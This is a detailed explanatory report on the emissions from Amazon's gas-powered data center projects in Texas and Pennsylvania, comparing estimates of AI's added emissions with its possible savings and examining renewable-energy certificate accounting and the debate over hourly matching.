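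In March 2026, the administration launched the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary pledge in which developers promise to bring their own power and protect other customers from higher costs. Amazon signed it. *“Bring Your Own Power” Can’t Fix Data Centers’ Emissions Problem* (Ramanan, 2026) warns that without limits on emissions, this approach could worsen local air pollution and put state climate goals at risk. A company can fully protect other customers' bills by burning gas on its own land. Two days before Amazon announced its commitment, the Senate blocked a bill that would have legally required data centers to pay the full cost of connecting to the grid.

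Texas has encouraged data centers to generate their own power. In June, Governor Greg Abbott ordered state regulators to make data centers pay for the electric infrastructure they need and to lower costs for households. Amazon says it wrote to him that month to affirm that it pays for its own infrastructure. GW Ranch has so far depended more on Texas than on the federal government, because the state issued its air permit.

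### Homer City and other gas plans

Until this year, Amazon had run all its data centers on grid power, according to Thomas, while competitors were already turning to on-site gas. Microsoft, for example, has signed a 20-year agreement to buy power from a 2.67 GW gas plant that Chevron is developing in the next county west of GW Ranch.

Amazon's second large gas project is in Homer City, Pennsylvania, where a coal plant closed in 2023. In August, Amazon confirmed it was in talks with the site's developers. By early October it had filed plans for 36 data centers on about 1,100 acres there, beside a 4.4 to 4.5 GW gas plant, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Amazon Files Plans for 36 Data Centers at Homer City Gas Plant* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AWS is building massive 36-building, 1,100-acre data center campus in Pennsylvania* that the plant would supply most of the campus's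 electricity.

Construction is further along at this plant than at GW Ranch. By late October, more than 2,000 people were working on it and the first of seven main turbines was on its foundation, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Homer City Update* (2026). The data centers still need county approval, and the review is due to end on January 12, 2027. Opponents are also challenging the plant's air permit.

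*What Is Happening in Homer City?* (2026), a fact sheet from the opposition group Concerned Residents of Western PA, cites Earthjustice's estimate that the Homer City plant will emit 10.5 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. If Amazon used the full output of Homer City and GW Ranch, the two plants would together emit roughly two-fifths as much as the whole company did in 2025. Earthjustice also used an EPA model to estimate that air pollution from Homer City would cause 13 to 22 early deaths and $210 million to $360 million in health damage a year. When Amazon says it pays the "full costs" of its power, it means the costs of supplying electricity, which don't include such damage.

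Homer City also complicates Amazon's claims about water. Garman writes that the company's average data center uses less than 13,000 gallons a day, about as much as 42 households, but that figure leaves out the power plant. The Homer City plant could take up to 34 million gallons a day from a local creek for cooling and lose up to 27 million of them to evaporation. Using that much water for cooling suggests a combined-cycle plant, which would burn less gas than GW Ranch for the same electricity but use far more water.

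## Whether AI will add more emissions than it helps to save

Many panelists at Climate Week thought AI could help meet climate goals despite data centers' heavy electricity use. This is plausible. According to the IEA's *AI and climate change*, existing uses of AI could cut the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2035 by about four times as much as data centers are likely to emit that year. But that would require companies to use AI to save energy far more widely than they do now, and nobody has a good estimate of how much extra consumption AI will encourage. The added emissions are more certain and have already begun in the United States.

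### The optimists' case

Evelyn Wang, vice president for energy and climate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defended AI that week, saying it could speed up the search for new catalysts, which help chemical reactions along and can reduce the energy those reactions need. She also expected data centers to stop adding to climate and water problems in about a decade, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Dominates Climate Week Discussions* (2026).

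Michal Nachmany, founder of the nonprofit Climate Policy Radar, was due to discuss how to make AI part of the solution with the heads of three companies, according to the group's event page, *AI's real job in the energy transition* (2026). Amazon's Kara Hurst appeared on a private panel with Jason Knauf, who runs the Earthshot Prize for environmental projects. One example from that discussion was an AI system developed by teenagers that detects wildfires faster than NASA, according to Stiffler's *From AI data centers to NASA-beating wildfire tech* (2026). Amazon sponsors the GeekWire podcast that moderated the panel.

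UN Secretary-General António Guterres was more guarded, saying in a speech on the first day of the General Assembly that the climate crisis was fueling instability and displacement, and that AI could help solve these problems or make them worse. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, warned AI leaders that they were losing public support and had to show that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks for most people. Two months later, countries at COP31, the UN climate summit in Turkey, were asked in a pledge to support AI but make sure it had sustainable power, according to The Irish Times' *AI arrives at Cop31 as both climate ally and climate problem* (2026).

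Most of the savings that AI can already deliver come from running existing equipment better. The IEA gives several examples:

- Better control of heating, ventilation and air conditioning can save around 10% of the energy a building uses for them.
- Better routes and driving can make vehicles 5% to 10% more efficient.
- A better fuel mix can make cement production over 2% more efficient.
- Software that analyzes satellite data can find methane leaks sooner, so that oil and gas companies can repair them.

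AI can also help electricity grid operators forecast wind and solar output more accurately, so they can keep fewer gas plants running on standby. Other AI software helps operators carry more power over existing lines, which lets them connect new wind and solar farms without waiting years for new lines.

### The clean energy that data centers pay for

Data centers also help fund clean energy. A wind or solar farm, like the gas plant at GW Ranch, is easier to finance once a large company signs a power purchase agreement, a contract to buy its output for many years at an agreed price.

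Technology companies signed about 40% of corporate agreements for renewable power worldwide in 2025, according to the IEA. Data center companies now have contracts for renewable electricity equal to almost half of what the sector uses.

These companies are also paying for technologies that few other customers would risk buying. Data centers' agreements with developers of small nuclear reactors grew from about 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW a year later. Geothermal companies have signed deals too, and one data center operator has ordered the largest battery project ever by energy capacity, four times the previous record. If these early orders make later projects cheaper, everyone who uses electricity could benefit.

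Venture capital investment in climate technology reached $26 billion in the first half of 2026, up 55% from last year, according to figures cited by Newsroom America. Data centers' need for power has drawn attention and money to low-emission electricity, but investment in carbon management and low-carbon fuels fell sharply.

It is hard to say how much all this reduces emissions. In *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers*, Carter, King and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy Rhodium Group estimate that clean power bought by companies of all kinds since 2014 supplies at least 4% of American electricity. They expect the investment in nuclear and geothermal power to matter too, but mostly later.

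Emissions at Microsoft, Google and Meta, which are among the biggest buyers of clean power, have risen since the companies set goals to cut them, largely because of data centers. GW Ranch and the nearby gas plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft could together emit up to 45 million metric tons a year, almost half as much as Washington state, where Microsoft and Amazon are based. *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) takes that figure from regulatory filings, which probably overstate what the plants will emit. Microsoft and Amazon say their climate goals haven't changed. Drew Wilkinson, who organized fellow Microsoft employees to demand tougher environmental measures, told Day and Chediak that companies that had set the standard for climate action were now adding fossil fuel infrastructure "at a breakneck pace."

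### How much data centers could add to US emissions

Jeremiah Johnson of North Carolina State University and colleagues published the most detailed recent estimate in Environmental Research Letters in May 2026. Their computer model finds the cheapest way to meet electricity demand under existing laws, including by building new power plants and running old ones harder. It covers 26 regions of the grid in the lower 48 states, hour by hour.

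NC State's *Data Centers Are Driving Up Power Bills* (2026) compares a future in which data centers and cryptocurrency mining grow as projected with one in which data centers don't grow. The growth would raise carbon dioxide emissions from US power plants by up to 28% by 2030. The University of Houston analysis puts the low end of the range at 13%. Cryptocurrency accounts for a smaller part of the new demand than data centers do, so the increase from data centers alone would be somewhat lower.

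Most of the extra emissions came from existing and new fossil fuel plants. In the model, Texas met the demand mainly with gas, while Northern Virginia, which has the country's densest cluster of data centers, burned more coal.

In August, Day and Chediak used a simpler method for Bloomberg News, based on 99 gas plants that developers have proposed for data centers, with a combined capacity of 126 GW. Running at 60% of capacity, the industry average, these plants would emit about 318 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. That would add 21% to the emissions of US power plants, which were about 1,485 million metric tons in 2025. If the new plants ran at full power all year, the increase would be about a third.

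The full-power case is close to impossible for isolated data centers. Because they need spare turbines, their turbines could average at most 59% to 77% of capacity, even if the data centers never slowed down. The 60% case is therefore much more realistic, and possibly a little high.

Other groups have published similar numbers. In 2025, several of the NC State study's researchers estimated an increase of 30%, or 275 million metric tons a year, according to Evolved Energy Research's *The grid under pressure*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Center Power Play* (2026) gives a range of 229 to 342 million metric tons for 2035 if the country doesn't adopt stronger clean energy policies. Carter and colleagues give the lowest figures.

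| Estimate | Year | Compared with | Increase in US power plant emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC State | 2030 | No data center growth | 13% to 28% |
| Evolved Energy Research | 2030 | No data center growth | 30% |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | 2035 | No added fossil fuel power for data centers | 19% to 29% |
| Day and Chediak | When all 99 plants are running | Actual emissions in 2025 | 21%, or about a third at full power |
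| Carter and colleagues | 2035 | Moderate data center growth | 6% to 13% |

These figures overlap, so adding them together would be wrong. A data center with its own gas plant may appear both in Day and Chediak's list and in the demand forecasts behind the other estimates.

AI could add emissions even if total emissions fall below today's level. Carter and colleagues expect US power plants to emit 6% to 22% less in 2035 than in 2024, even with fast data center growth, because solar and wind keep replacing older plants. Without the extra growth, emissions would fall further. The researchers assume normal market conditions, but acknowledge that trade disputes and the Trump administration's efforts to slow wind and solar have made conditions far from normal.

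US emissions rose in 2025 as power plants burned more coal, according to Latitude Media's *US emissions jumped in 2025 as more coal met power demand*. Rhodium analyst Michael Gaffney attributed part of the rise to weather, but thought power plant emissions rose because of how the grid was meeting new demand. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that this demand has kept some aging coal plants open. Steve Piper of S&P Global Energy told the outlet that he still expected coal to decline, but more slowly because of AI.

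### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference between Carter and colleagues' estimate and the others comes from its baseline, which already assumes that data centers will nearly double their electricity use by 2030. The 6% to 13% figure covers only the effect of growth beyond that.

Forecasts of demand also vary. For 2030, the gap between the lowest and highest is larger than the current electricity use of California and Florida combined. Forecasts based on requests for grid connections, which overstate real demand, are higher than those based on shipments of computer hardware. The newest forecasts also tend to be higher. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, projects that data centers will use 9% to 17% of US electricity in 2030, and its range for total demand is 60% above the institute's previous one.

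Carter and colleagues find that existing gas and coal plants would supply 55% to 85% of the extra electricity in 2030, because new plants take years to build. By 2035, developers would have had time to build more. They would mostly build solar and wind if clean technology gets cheaper quickly and fossil fuels are expensive, or gas plants if gas is very cheap.

In the NC State model, cheap gas also lowers emissions before data centers are added, because it pushes coal plants out of the market. But many of those plants are still standing, and they run again when data centers need more electricity, so data centers add more emissions when gas is cheap. When gas is expensive, wind and solar are the better choice for meeting new demand, so data centers add less.

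Percentages can mislead too, because they depend on how clean the rest of the grid is. An increase of 275 million metric tons is 30% if power plants would otherwise emit about 920 million, but 23% if they would emit about 1,200 million, the baseline that the Union of Concerned Scientists' figures imply. Federal policy may explain some of the difference between these baselines. The 2025 modeling assumed that tax credits for clean energy would continue, but Congress has since removed much of that support.

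The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group that opposes the expansion, gives an even larger percentage. Its *AI Data Center Boom Threatens U.S. Climate Goals* warned that data centers could account for 44% of the emissions US power plants can produce in 2035 if the country is to meet President Biden's climate target. The share is so high partly because the target would require power plants to emit much less than they do now.

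Policy could affect emissions more than data centers do. The Union of Concerned Scientists estimates that restoring the tax credits would reduce power plant emissions by a third between 2026 and 2035, even if data centers more than doubled their electricity demand.

### Announced gas plants and real ones

Day and Chediak's 21% figure depends on developers building all 99 plants, which the reporters consider unlikely. Cleanview's shorter list has nearly 60 projects totaling 90 GW, of which only about 2 GW is running.

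The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030. At the emission rate and 60% usage that Day and Chediak assume, those plants would emit 38 to 68 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, or roughly 3% to 5% of current US power plant emissions. This range is a much better guide to the next few years than the 21%. It doesn't include all the emissions data centers cause, however, because a developer that gives up on its own gas plant may connect to the grid instead and make other plants burn more fuel.

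Experts say it is nearly impossible to tell real proposals from fanciful ones, according to Canary Media's *America's big but uncertain gas boom*. A developer can announce a plant before it has a customer, turbines or a loan. Applying for an air permit costs little compared with building a plant, and a site with a permit is easier to sell to a technology company. Many developers are therefore offering sites to the same few customers, who will not need them all.

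GW Ranch began without a named customer. Proposals like it are worth taking seriously once they have a customer, turbines on order and crews clearing the land. Thomas reports that in recent months, a growing share of the projects on Cleanview's list have started construction and signed important customers. Texas would be most affected, since data centers would directly use nearly half of the gas plant capacity that developers have proposed there.

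### How much AI could save

IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) gives the most widely cited estimate of AI's possible savings. It uses real case studies of existing uses of AI to calculate how much they would save if whole industries adopted them. It estimates that AI could reduce carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 million metric tons in 2035. The body of the report gives this as around 4% of the world's energy emissions, although Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes a figure of 5% from it.

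The IEA says this is an estimate of what is possible, not a forecast. To save as much as data centers emit in the agency's central case, AI would have to spread to about a third of energy-intensive industry, a quarter of high-tech industry and 15% of other light industry. The agency sees "no momentum" that would lead to adoption on the scale of the full estimate, and says the savings in 2035 could be marginal without it.

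Many companies lack the staff and equipment to use AI. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier to using more of it. Much equipment also has no digital connection, and companies are often reluctant to share data. Only 2% of the money raised by energy startups had gone to companies focused on AI, according to an analysis in RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication.

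Companies also adopt AI for reasons that have little to do with emissions. The IEA asked more than 190 energy companies what they expected from AI in the long run, and the most common answers were higher output and faster project development. An oil company can use the same kind of software to find leaks or to produce more oil.

The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out breakthroughs that AI might help produce. A much better battery or a cheaper way to make clean fuel could eventually save more emissions than all current applications combined. This is the strongest part of Wang's argument, but also the hardest to quantify. A discovery made in 2030 would need years of testing and factory construction, so it would probably do little to cut emissions by 2035.

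### When savings lead to more consumption

Making something cheaper or easier usually leads people to use more of it, which economists call a rebound effect. Suppose AI reduces the fuel that cars burn per mile by 10%. If people then drive 5% more, total fuel use falls by only 5.5%, and if they drive 11% more, almost no fuel is saved.

The IEA gives two examples of how AI could increase emissions. AI could lower the cost of producing oil and gas, which would encourage people to burn more, and self-driving cars could draw passengers away from buses and trains. The agency's 2025 report doesn't estimate an upper limit for these effects, because nobody knows how people will respond to products that are only starting to appear.

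AI could also raise energy use by making the whole economy grow faster. In April 2026, the IEA estimated that this extra growth could increase the world's energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. In the same report, it estimated that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules, or 3% of the energy that homes, businesses and vehicles consume. The two percentages are of slightly different totals, so the comparison is rough, but the added demand could cancel about a third of the savings or exceed them.

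Emissions don't have to rise in proportion to energy use. The IEA expects the additional economic growth from AI mainly in service industries and rich countries, where each dollar of output takes less energy. It also finds that energy policy and technology will affect demand far more than AI-driven growth will. The extra energy use would presumably also benefit people, since they would be richer. But any count of AI's emissions savings toward climate goals should also subtract the emissions from the growth AI causes.

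### Both sides in the same unit

The table lists the main estimates in millions of metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. The last column compares each with the 35,000 million metric tons the world emitted from burning fuel in 2024.

| Source or saving | Million metric tons a year | Compared with world emissions from fuel in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All data centers, 2024 | 180 | 0.5% |
| All data centers, 2035, IEA's latest projection | About 350 | 1.0% |
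| All data centers, 2035, if AI grows very fast | About 500 | 1.4% |
| All 99 proposed US gas plants, at 60% of capacity | 318 | 0.9% |
| On-site gas plants the IEA expects by 2030 | 38 to 68 | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| Possible savings from AI, 2035 | 1,400 | 4.0% |

AI therefore accounted for less than 0.5% of world emissions in 2024, since data centers also stream video, store files and run ordinary websites. Data centers used 17% more electricity in 2025, which would bring their emissions to about 210 million metric tons, or 0.6%, if the electricity was no cleaner than in 2024. These figures cover only electricity, not chip manufacturing or data center construction, which make up a large part of emissions at a company like Amazon.

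The IEA's totals may also understate data centers' effect on emissions. Its figure for the whole world in 2035 is about the same as the Union of Concerned Scientists' high estimate for the United States alone. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) traced American data centers to the power plants in their regions and estimated their emissions at 106 million metric tons a year, well over half of the IEA's world total for 2024.

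The first gap probably exists because the IEA counts the emissions from the electricity data centers use, while the Union of Concerned Scientists looks at which power plants run because of data centers. American electricity emits roughly 0.35 metric tons per megawatt-hour on average, but a coal plant that stays open to serve a data center emits about 1. The second approach is better for judging the effect of building more data centers.

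On the IEA's figures, AI would have to achieve a quarter of its possible emissions savings to offset data centers' emissions in 2035, or more than a third if AI grows very fast. The share would be higher if data centers cause more emissions than the IEA counts, and higher still after accounting for rebound effects. AI could save enough by 2035 but is unlikely to by 2030. Coal and gas plants are already meeting demand from data centers, while most of the savings depend on thousands of companies changing how they operate.

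The comparison is also little help in judging any particular data center. Most of the savings the IEA describes come from fairly specialized software for jobs such as controlling a building's heating or planning delivery routes. This software needs far less computing than video generators and AI agents, and companies could adopt much of it without another gigawatt of data centers. To count the savings in favor of a project like GW Ranch, Amazon would have to show that they depend on the computing it plans to do there.

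## Whether renewable energy purchases cancel Amazon's gas emissions

Amazon says it matches 100% of its electricity with renewable energy, while Amazon Employees for Climate Justice puts the figure at about 22%. Both can be correct because they measure different things. Amazon compares the renewable electricity it counts as its own with the electricity it uses worldwide over a year. The workers estimate the renewable share of electricity on the local grids that supply Amazon's US data centers.

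Neither figure shows whether Amazon can make up for burning gas at GW Ranch. Under today's accounting rules, it could probably buy enough certificates to report no emissions from the plant's electricity. But its purchases would reduce emissions elsewhere only if they led to new wind and solar farms that replaced power from fossil fuels.

### How Amazon gets to 100%

Amazon (2024) announced in July that it had reached its goal of 100% renewable energy, seven years before the original deadline of 2030. It also reported 100% for 2024 and 2025.

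Amazon's *Renewable Energy Methodology* (2025) gives the formula. Amazon takes the electricity generated during the year by renewable projects it has "enabled," mostly through long-term contracts with wind and solar farms. It adds the renewable part of the grid electricity it used, then divides the sum by its total consumption. If a data center used 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) from a grid that was 30% renewable, Amazon would count 30 MWh from the grid and need only 70 MWh from the projects it enabled to reach 100%.

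Amazon aims to buy renewable power in the grids where it operates, but sometimes buys it elsewhere. When its renewable projects generate less than expected, it fills the gap with "unbundled" certificates, which are claims to renewable electricity sold separately from the electricity itself. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on the 2025 figure describes both practices. The accountants found nothing to correct, but they gave only limited assurance, which involves much less checking than a full examination, and they tested the figure against Amazon's own formula.

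### Where the 22% comes from

The workers published their estimate in *Burns Trust*, a July 2024 report by Amazon Employees for Climate Justice. They listed Amazon's data centers in each US state, looked up the renewable share of the local electricity, and calculated an average weighted toward states with more data centers. The share was as low as 7% in the region that includes Northern Virginia, where Amazon has its largest cluster of data centers.

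The estimate leaves out data centers abroad and all of Amazon's warehouses, shops and offices, so it is not directly comparable with the company-wide 100%. People who repeat the estimate often don't mention these exclusions, and Data Center Dynamics' *Amazon staff say company is distorting the truth on renewable energy progress* didn't either. The estimate is also rough because it weights states by the number of data centers rather than by how much electricity they use.

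A utility with a low renewable share can still get much of its electricity from nuclear plants, which emit no carbon dioxide when generating power but don't count as renewable. Dominion Energy, which serves much of Northern Virginia's data center cluster, got 60% of its generation from fossil fuels in 2023, 1.5% from renewables, and most of the rest from nuclear.

Renewables supplied a little over a fifth of all US electricity when the workers did their research, so their 22% figure mainly shows that Amazon's data centers run on ordinary grid power. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks "100% renewable" describes the power reaching the buildings, but the figure doesn't measure what Amazon's purchases achieve.

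Amazon does not seem to have responded directly to the 22% figure. The workers' group was still using it on Democracy Now! in September 2026, more than two years later. By then, Amazon had expanded its portfolio from just over 500 renewable projects to 712 and opened many new data centers, so an updated estimate could be higher or lower. Amazon plans to start reporting what share of the energy powering its operations is carbon-free, which would include nuclear.

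*Burns Trust* makes a stronger criticism than the 22% figure. Amazon said in a 2023 disclosure that 68% of its renewable energy certificates were unbundled, and the workers conclude that these paid for no new wind or solar farms. Amazon's methodology suggests an explanation: projects take two to three years to start running after Amazon signs a contract, and in the meantime it may buy certificates to match what they are due to produce. If so, the certificates were partly a stopgap for farms that Amazon was helping to build. It is unclear how much of the 2025 total was unbundled.

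### How companies count emissions from electricity

Most large companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting standards that divides emissions into three "scopes." Scope 1 covers fuel that a company burns itself, such as diesel in its delivery vans. Scope 2 covers the generation of energy, mostly electricity, that the company "both buys and uses," in the words of GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation*. Scope 3 covers nearly everything else, including suppliers and construction.

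Since 2015, companies have had to calculate Scope 2 in two ways, which GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes:

- The **location-based method** multiplies the electricity a company uses by the average emissions rate of the local grid. Buying renewable energy makes no difference unless it changes the grid itself.
- The **market-based method** uses the company's contracts. Electricity that it covers with wind or solar certificates counts as zero emissions, and the rest gets an emissions rate for power that nobody has claimed, or a grid average.

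A renewable energy certificate is the record that connects a contract for renewable power to a buyer's claim to that power. A wind farm's owner receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour the farm generates, and can sell it with the electricity or separately. The final buyer "retires" the certificate so that nobody else can use it, and may then claim one megawatt-hour of renewable power. No electricity has to travel from the wind farm to the buyer. STX Group, which trades certificates, notes that a company can use them across a wide area, such as the US and Canada.

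A second *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* from Ernst & Young puts Amazon's 2025 electricity emissions at 3.74 million metric tons by the market-based method and 21.82 million by the location-based method. Amazon uses the lower figure in its total footprint of about 81 million metric tons. The higher one would raise the total to about 99 million. The gap between the two methods grew from about 10 million metric tons in 2022 to 18 million in 2025.

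Even the lower figure isn't zero, although Amazon says it matched all its electricity with renewable energy. This is probably mainly because Amazon counts renewable power already in the grid toward its 100% without holding certificates for all of it, and the market-based method assigns an emissions rate to electricity without a certificate.

### Annual and hourly matching

Amazon compares its total electricity use and renewable purchases over a whole year, but they could instead be compared hour by hour. Suppose a data center uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) over a day at a steady rate, with 25 MWh used in the six hours around midday and 75 MWh in the other eighteen. Its owner buys 100 MWh of solar power, all generated in the six midday hours. The grid emits 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per MWh at all times.

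Annual matching compares only total purchases with total use. The owner bought 100 MWh and used 100 MWh, so the match is 100%. A full year of identical days would also give a 100% match.

Hourly matching counts solar power only up to what the data center was using at the time, so the owner can claim 25 MWh. The remaining 75 MWh of solar power went to other customers, and other power plants supplied the 75 MWh the data center used at night.

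| Method | Electricity matched | Emissions reported |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | Does not apply | 40 metric tons |
| Market-based, annual matching | 100% | 0 |
| Market-based, hourly matching | 25% | 30 metric tons |

The same power plants ran in all three cases. The purchase's effect on the climate depends on what would have happened without it. If the solar farm exists only because of this buyer, and each megawatt-hour replaces one from a gas plant that emits 0.4 metric tons, the purchase avoids 40 metric tons. That offsets all of the data center's emissions, even though hourly matching still gives a total of 30 metric tons. The purchase avoids nothing if the farm would have run anyway, even though annual matching gives a total of zero.

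Timing also affects the real result. On a grid that already has more solar power than it can use at midday, some of the extra 75 MWh would replace nothing. At night, the data center would still need power from other plants.

### How GW Ranch would appear in Amazon's accounts

Amazon counts direct emissions from assets under its "operational control," meaning it has the authority to set and carry out their operating policies. Because Pacifico owns the plant at GW Ranch and will sell the electricity, the emissions would be Scope 1 for Pacifico and Scope 2 for Amazon.

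If Amazon bought the plant, or its contract gave it control over operations, the plant's emissions would count as Amazon's Scope 1 emissions. Certificates could not reduce them, because certificates apply only to purchased electricity. Control of the turbines could therefore determine whether Amazon reports 22 million metric tons a year or none, although the effect on the climate would be the same. The table shows the possibilities for a plant supplying a steady 5 GW.

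| How Amazon would count the plant | Added emissions, million metric tons a year |
|---|---|
| Scope 1, if Amazon controlled the plant | 22 |
| Scope 2, location-based | 22 |
| Scope 2, market-based, without certificates | 22 |
| Scope 2, market-based, with certificates for all the electricity | Probably 0 |

The location-based figure assumes that Amazon would use the plant's own emissions rate, which is the natural choice because the campus has no grid average to use. Using that rate would roughly double Amazon's location-based total.

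The last row is the least certain. Certificates from Texas wind and solar farms come from the right country, and the current rules don't require that the electricity be able to reach the buyer. But certificates are usually justified on the grounds that nobody can trace power through a shared grid. At GW Ranch, the power would clearly come from the gas plant next door, so an auditor might object to calling it renewable. Amazon does not seem to have said how it will report the plant. Even if it bought certificates for every megawatt-hour, methane leaks from the wells and pipelines would still belong in Scope 3.

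Certificates can also cost as little as $0.35 each, according to the workers. A 5 GW campus would need about 44 million a year, which would cost about $15 million at that price. Even at ten times the price, the bill would be less than 0.1% of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026. A payment of 35 cents per megawatt-hour is far too small to persuade anyone to build a wind farm. A long-term contract to buy the farm's electricity is much more likely to do so.

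### Amazon's wind and solar farms in Texas

Amazon defends GW Ranch by citing its nearly 10 GW of carbon-free energy projects in Texas, CTV News reported. Texas has about 35% of Amazon's contracted US wind and solar capacity, according to S&P Global's *Amazon delivers on green commitments, but emissions rise amid the AI boom* (2026). Amazon has also agreed to buy up to 1.2 GW from the Comanche Peak nuclear plant southwest of Dallas, for a different data center campus. It is unclear whether the 10 GW includes that deal.

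Wind and solar farms produce much less than their full capacity over a year, so 10 GW of them may not cover the 5 GW that GW Ranch needs. Amazon expects about 131 TWh a year from its worldwide portfolio of 42 GW. At the same rate, 10 GW in Texas would generate about 31 TWh, or roughly 70% of the 44 TWh that a 5 GW campus would use.

Amazon also needs those projects for its existing operations. Its 100% figure for 2025 includes power from the Texas farms that were already running, and it can retire each certificate only once. If it assigned those farms' certificates to GW Ranch, it would have to find other renewable power for the data centers they cover now.

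To keep claiming that it matches 100% of its electricity use with renewable energy, Amazon would therefore have to add renewable power as fast as GW Ranch grows. The full campus would use more electricity than the 38.7 TWh the entire company consumed in 2022. Matching that use would take about 14 GW of additional wind and solar capacity at the average output of Amazon's portfolio. Because the campus has no grid supply, Amazon could not count a share of grid power there as renewable.

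If each megawatt-hour from those additional farms replaced one from an efficient gas plant emitting 0.4 metric tons per megawatt-hour, they would avoid about 17.5 million metric tons a year, compared with the 22 million from GW Ranch. If they replaced some coal power, they might offset all of the plant's emissions. They would avoid less if they competed for the same sunny hours, or if other buyers would have paid for them anyway. Existing farms can't offset new emissions this way, because they were already reducing emissions before GW Ranch.

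### The fight over the accounting rules

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol has been revising its electricity rules since 2022. In October 2025, it proposed that large companies match certificates to their electricity use hour by hour. The certificates would also have to come from power that could plausibly be delivered to where the company uses it. Most organizations would be exempt from hourly matching, and a "legacy clause" would protect existing long-term contracts.

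The delivery rule would matter most at GW Ranch. On a plain reading, certificates from the rest of Texas would not count until Amazon connected the site to the grid, though the legacy clause might still allow certificates from existing contracts.

Of 909 people and organizations that answered the question on hourly matching, 70% gave the proposal little or no support, according to OneStop ESG's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* (2026). Only 12% of companies were in favor. Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reports that nonprofits and academics were evenly split. Opponents worried that the rule would discourage companies from buying clean energy and would be hard to administer. Companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62% of all respondents to the consultation, so the overall result reflects business opinion more than the merits of the rule.

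In July 2026, the Protocol's standards board asked its technical working group to develop several alternative approaches. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) forecast a second consultation later in the year and a final standard in 2027. The 2015 rules still apply, and by early December there was no sign that the consultation had opened. Trellis reports that the Protocol's chief executive declined to discuss a timeline.

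Another standard-setter, the Science Based Targets initiative, has moved faster. The initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, has left hourly matching optional for now but will require major energy users to disclose how closely they match, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026). This probably won't affect Amazon, because the initiative removed it from its list of participating companies after Amazon failed to submit its targets as promised.

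Google is the most prominent corporate supporter of hourly accounting. In 2020, it set a goal of running on carbon-free energy by 2030, at every hour and on every grid where it operates. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes how Google tracks its purchases with certificates that record the hour of generation. Google and Microsoft helped the nonprofit EnergyTag develop a standard for such certificates.

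Amazon joined Apple and other companies in asking the Protocol to make the hourly and delivery rules optional, according to *Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric Warn GHG Protocol that Tougher Scope 2 Reporting*. The signatories argued that strict rules would steer money away from large, long-term contracts for new renewable projects. Amazon also co-founded the Emissions First Partnership, which lobbies for accounting rules that support investment in clean energy and batteries. The workers' group accuses Amazon of pressing for weaker rules, according to GeekWire's *The cost of the AI boom* (2026). Amazon has an interest in the outcome because stricter matching could raise its reported electricity emissions by millions of tons.

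### Which method would cut more emissions

Renewable energy certificates were supposed to fund new renewable projects, but often they didn't. A 2022 study in *Nature Climate Change*, which *Burns Trust* cites, estimated that if companies kept using certificates in the same way, 42% of the cuts they had promised in their electricity emissions would not happen in reality.

Unlike annual matching, hourly matching gives companies a reason to pay for batteries or for clean power at night. A scientific review, *Comments on the GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision*, concludes that the proposed rules would help clean up grids, especially those with so much wind and solar that progress might otherwise stall. In 2021, Princeton University researchers found that, in models of parts of the United States, hourly matching cut emissions more than annual matching but cost more.

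The best argument against making the stricter rule mandatory is its higher cost. If enough companies stopped buying clean energy, the rule could reduce emissions less overall, even though each remaining purchase reduced them more. Researchers can't settle this with models in which companies keep buying regardless of cost.

Gavin McCormick of WattTime, a nonprofit that measures power plant emissions, told Trellis it would be cheaper and better for the climate if companies reported how much their investments reduce emissions, wherever those investments are. A solar farm that replaces coal power in one state would then earn more credit than one in a state where solar power is already plentiful. This is close to what a buyer who cares about the climate would want to know, but it requires estimating what would have happened without the investment, and companies have an incentive to choose favorable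 estimates. The Protocol's working group is reconsidering this approach too.

Hourly matching with a delivery rule would be simple to apply to an off-grid gas plant. The match would be zero in every hour unless Amazon added solar panels or another clean source at GW Ranch.

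## Whether data centers could run on clean power instead of gas

Solar panels and batteries could supply most of a West Texas data center's electricity, and a developer starting today could probably have them running before a new gas plant. But the electricity would cost more, and powering a campus as large as GW Ranch this way would take far more land than Amazon has there. Pacifico says it already has its turbines, so gas is probably faster for the first phase. Amazon's argument for gas is much weaker for the phases planned for around 2030.

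### How much solar power a 1 GW data center needs

A solar farm reaches its full output only in strong sunlight. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) assumes that a West Texas farm with sun-tracking panels would average 28.4% of its full output over a year. Matching the annual electricity use of a data center that draws a steady 1 GW would therefore take about 3.5 GW of panels (1 divided by 0.284).

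Batteries increase the solar capacity needed because they lose some of the energy they store. S&P Global estimates that each gigawatt of demand requires about 4.3 GW of panels, assuming all the solar power passes through a battery that returns 80% of it. This estimate is slightly high, since daytime power can go straight to the servers.

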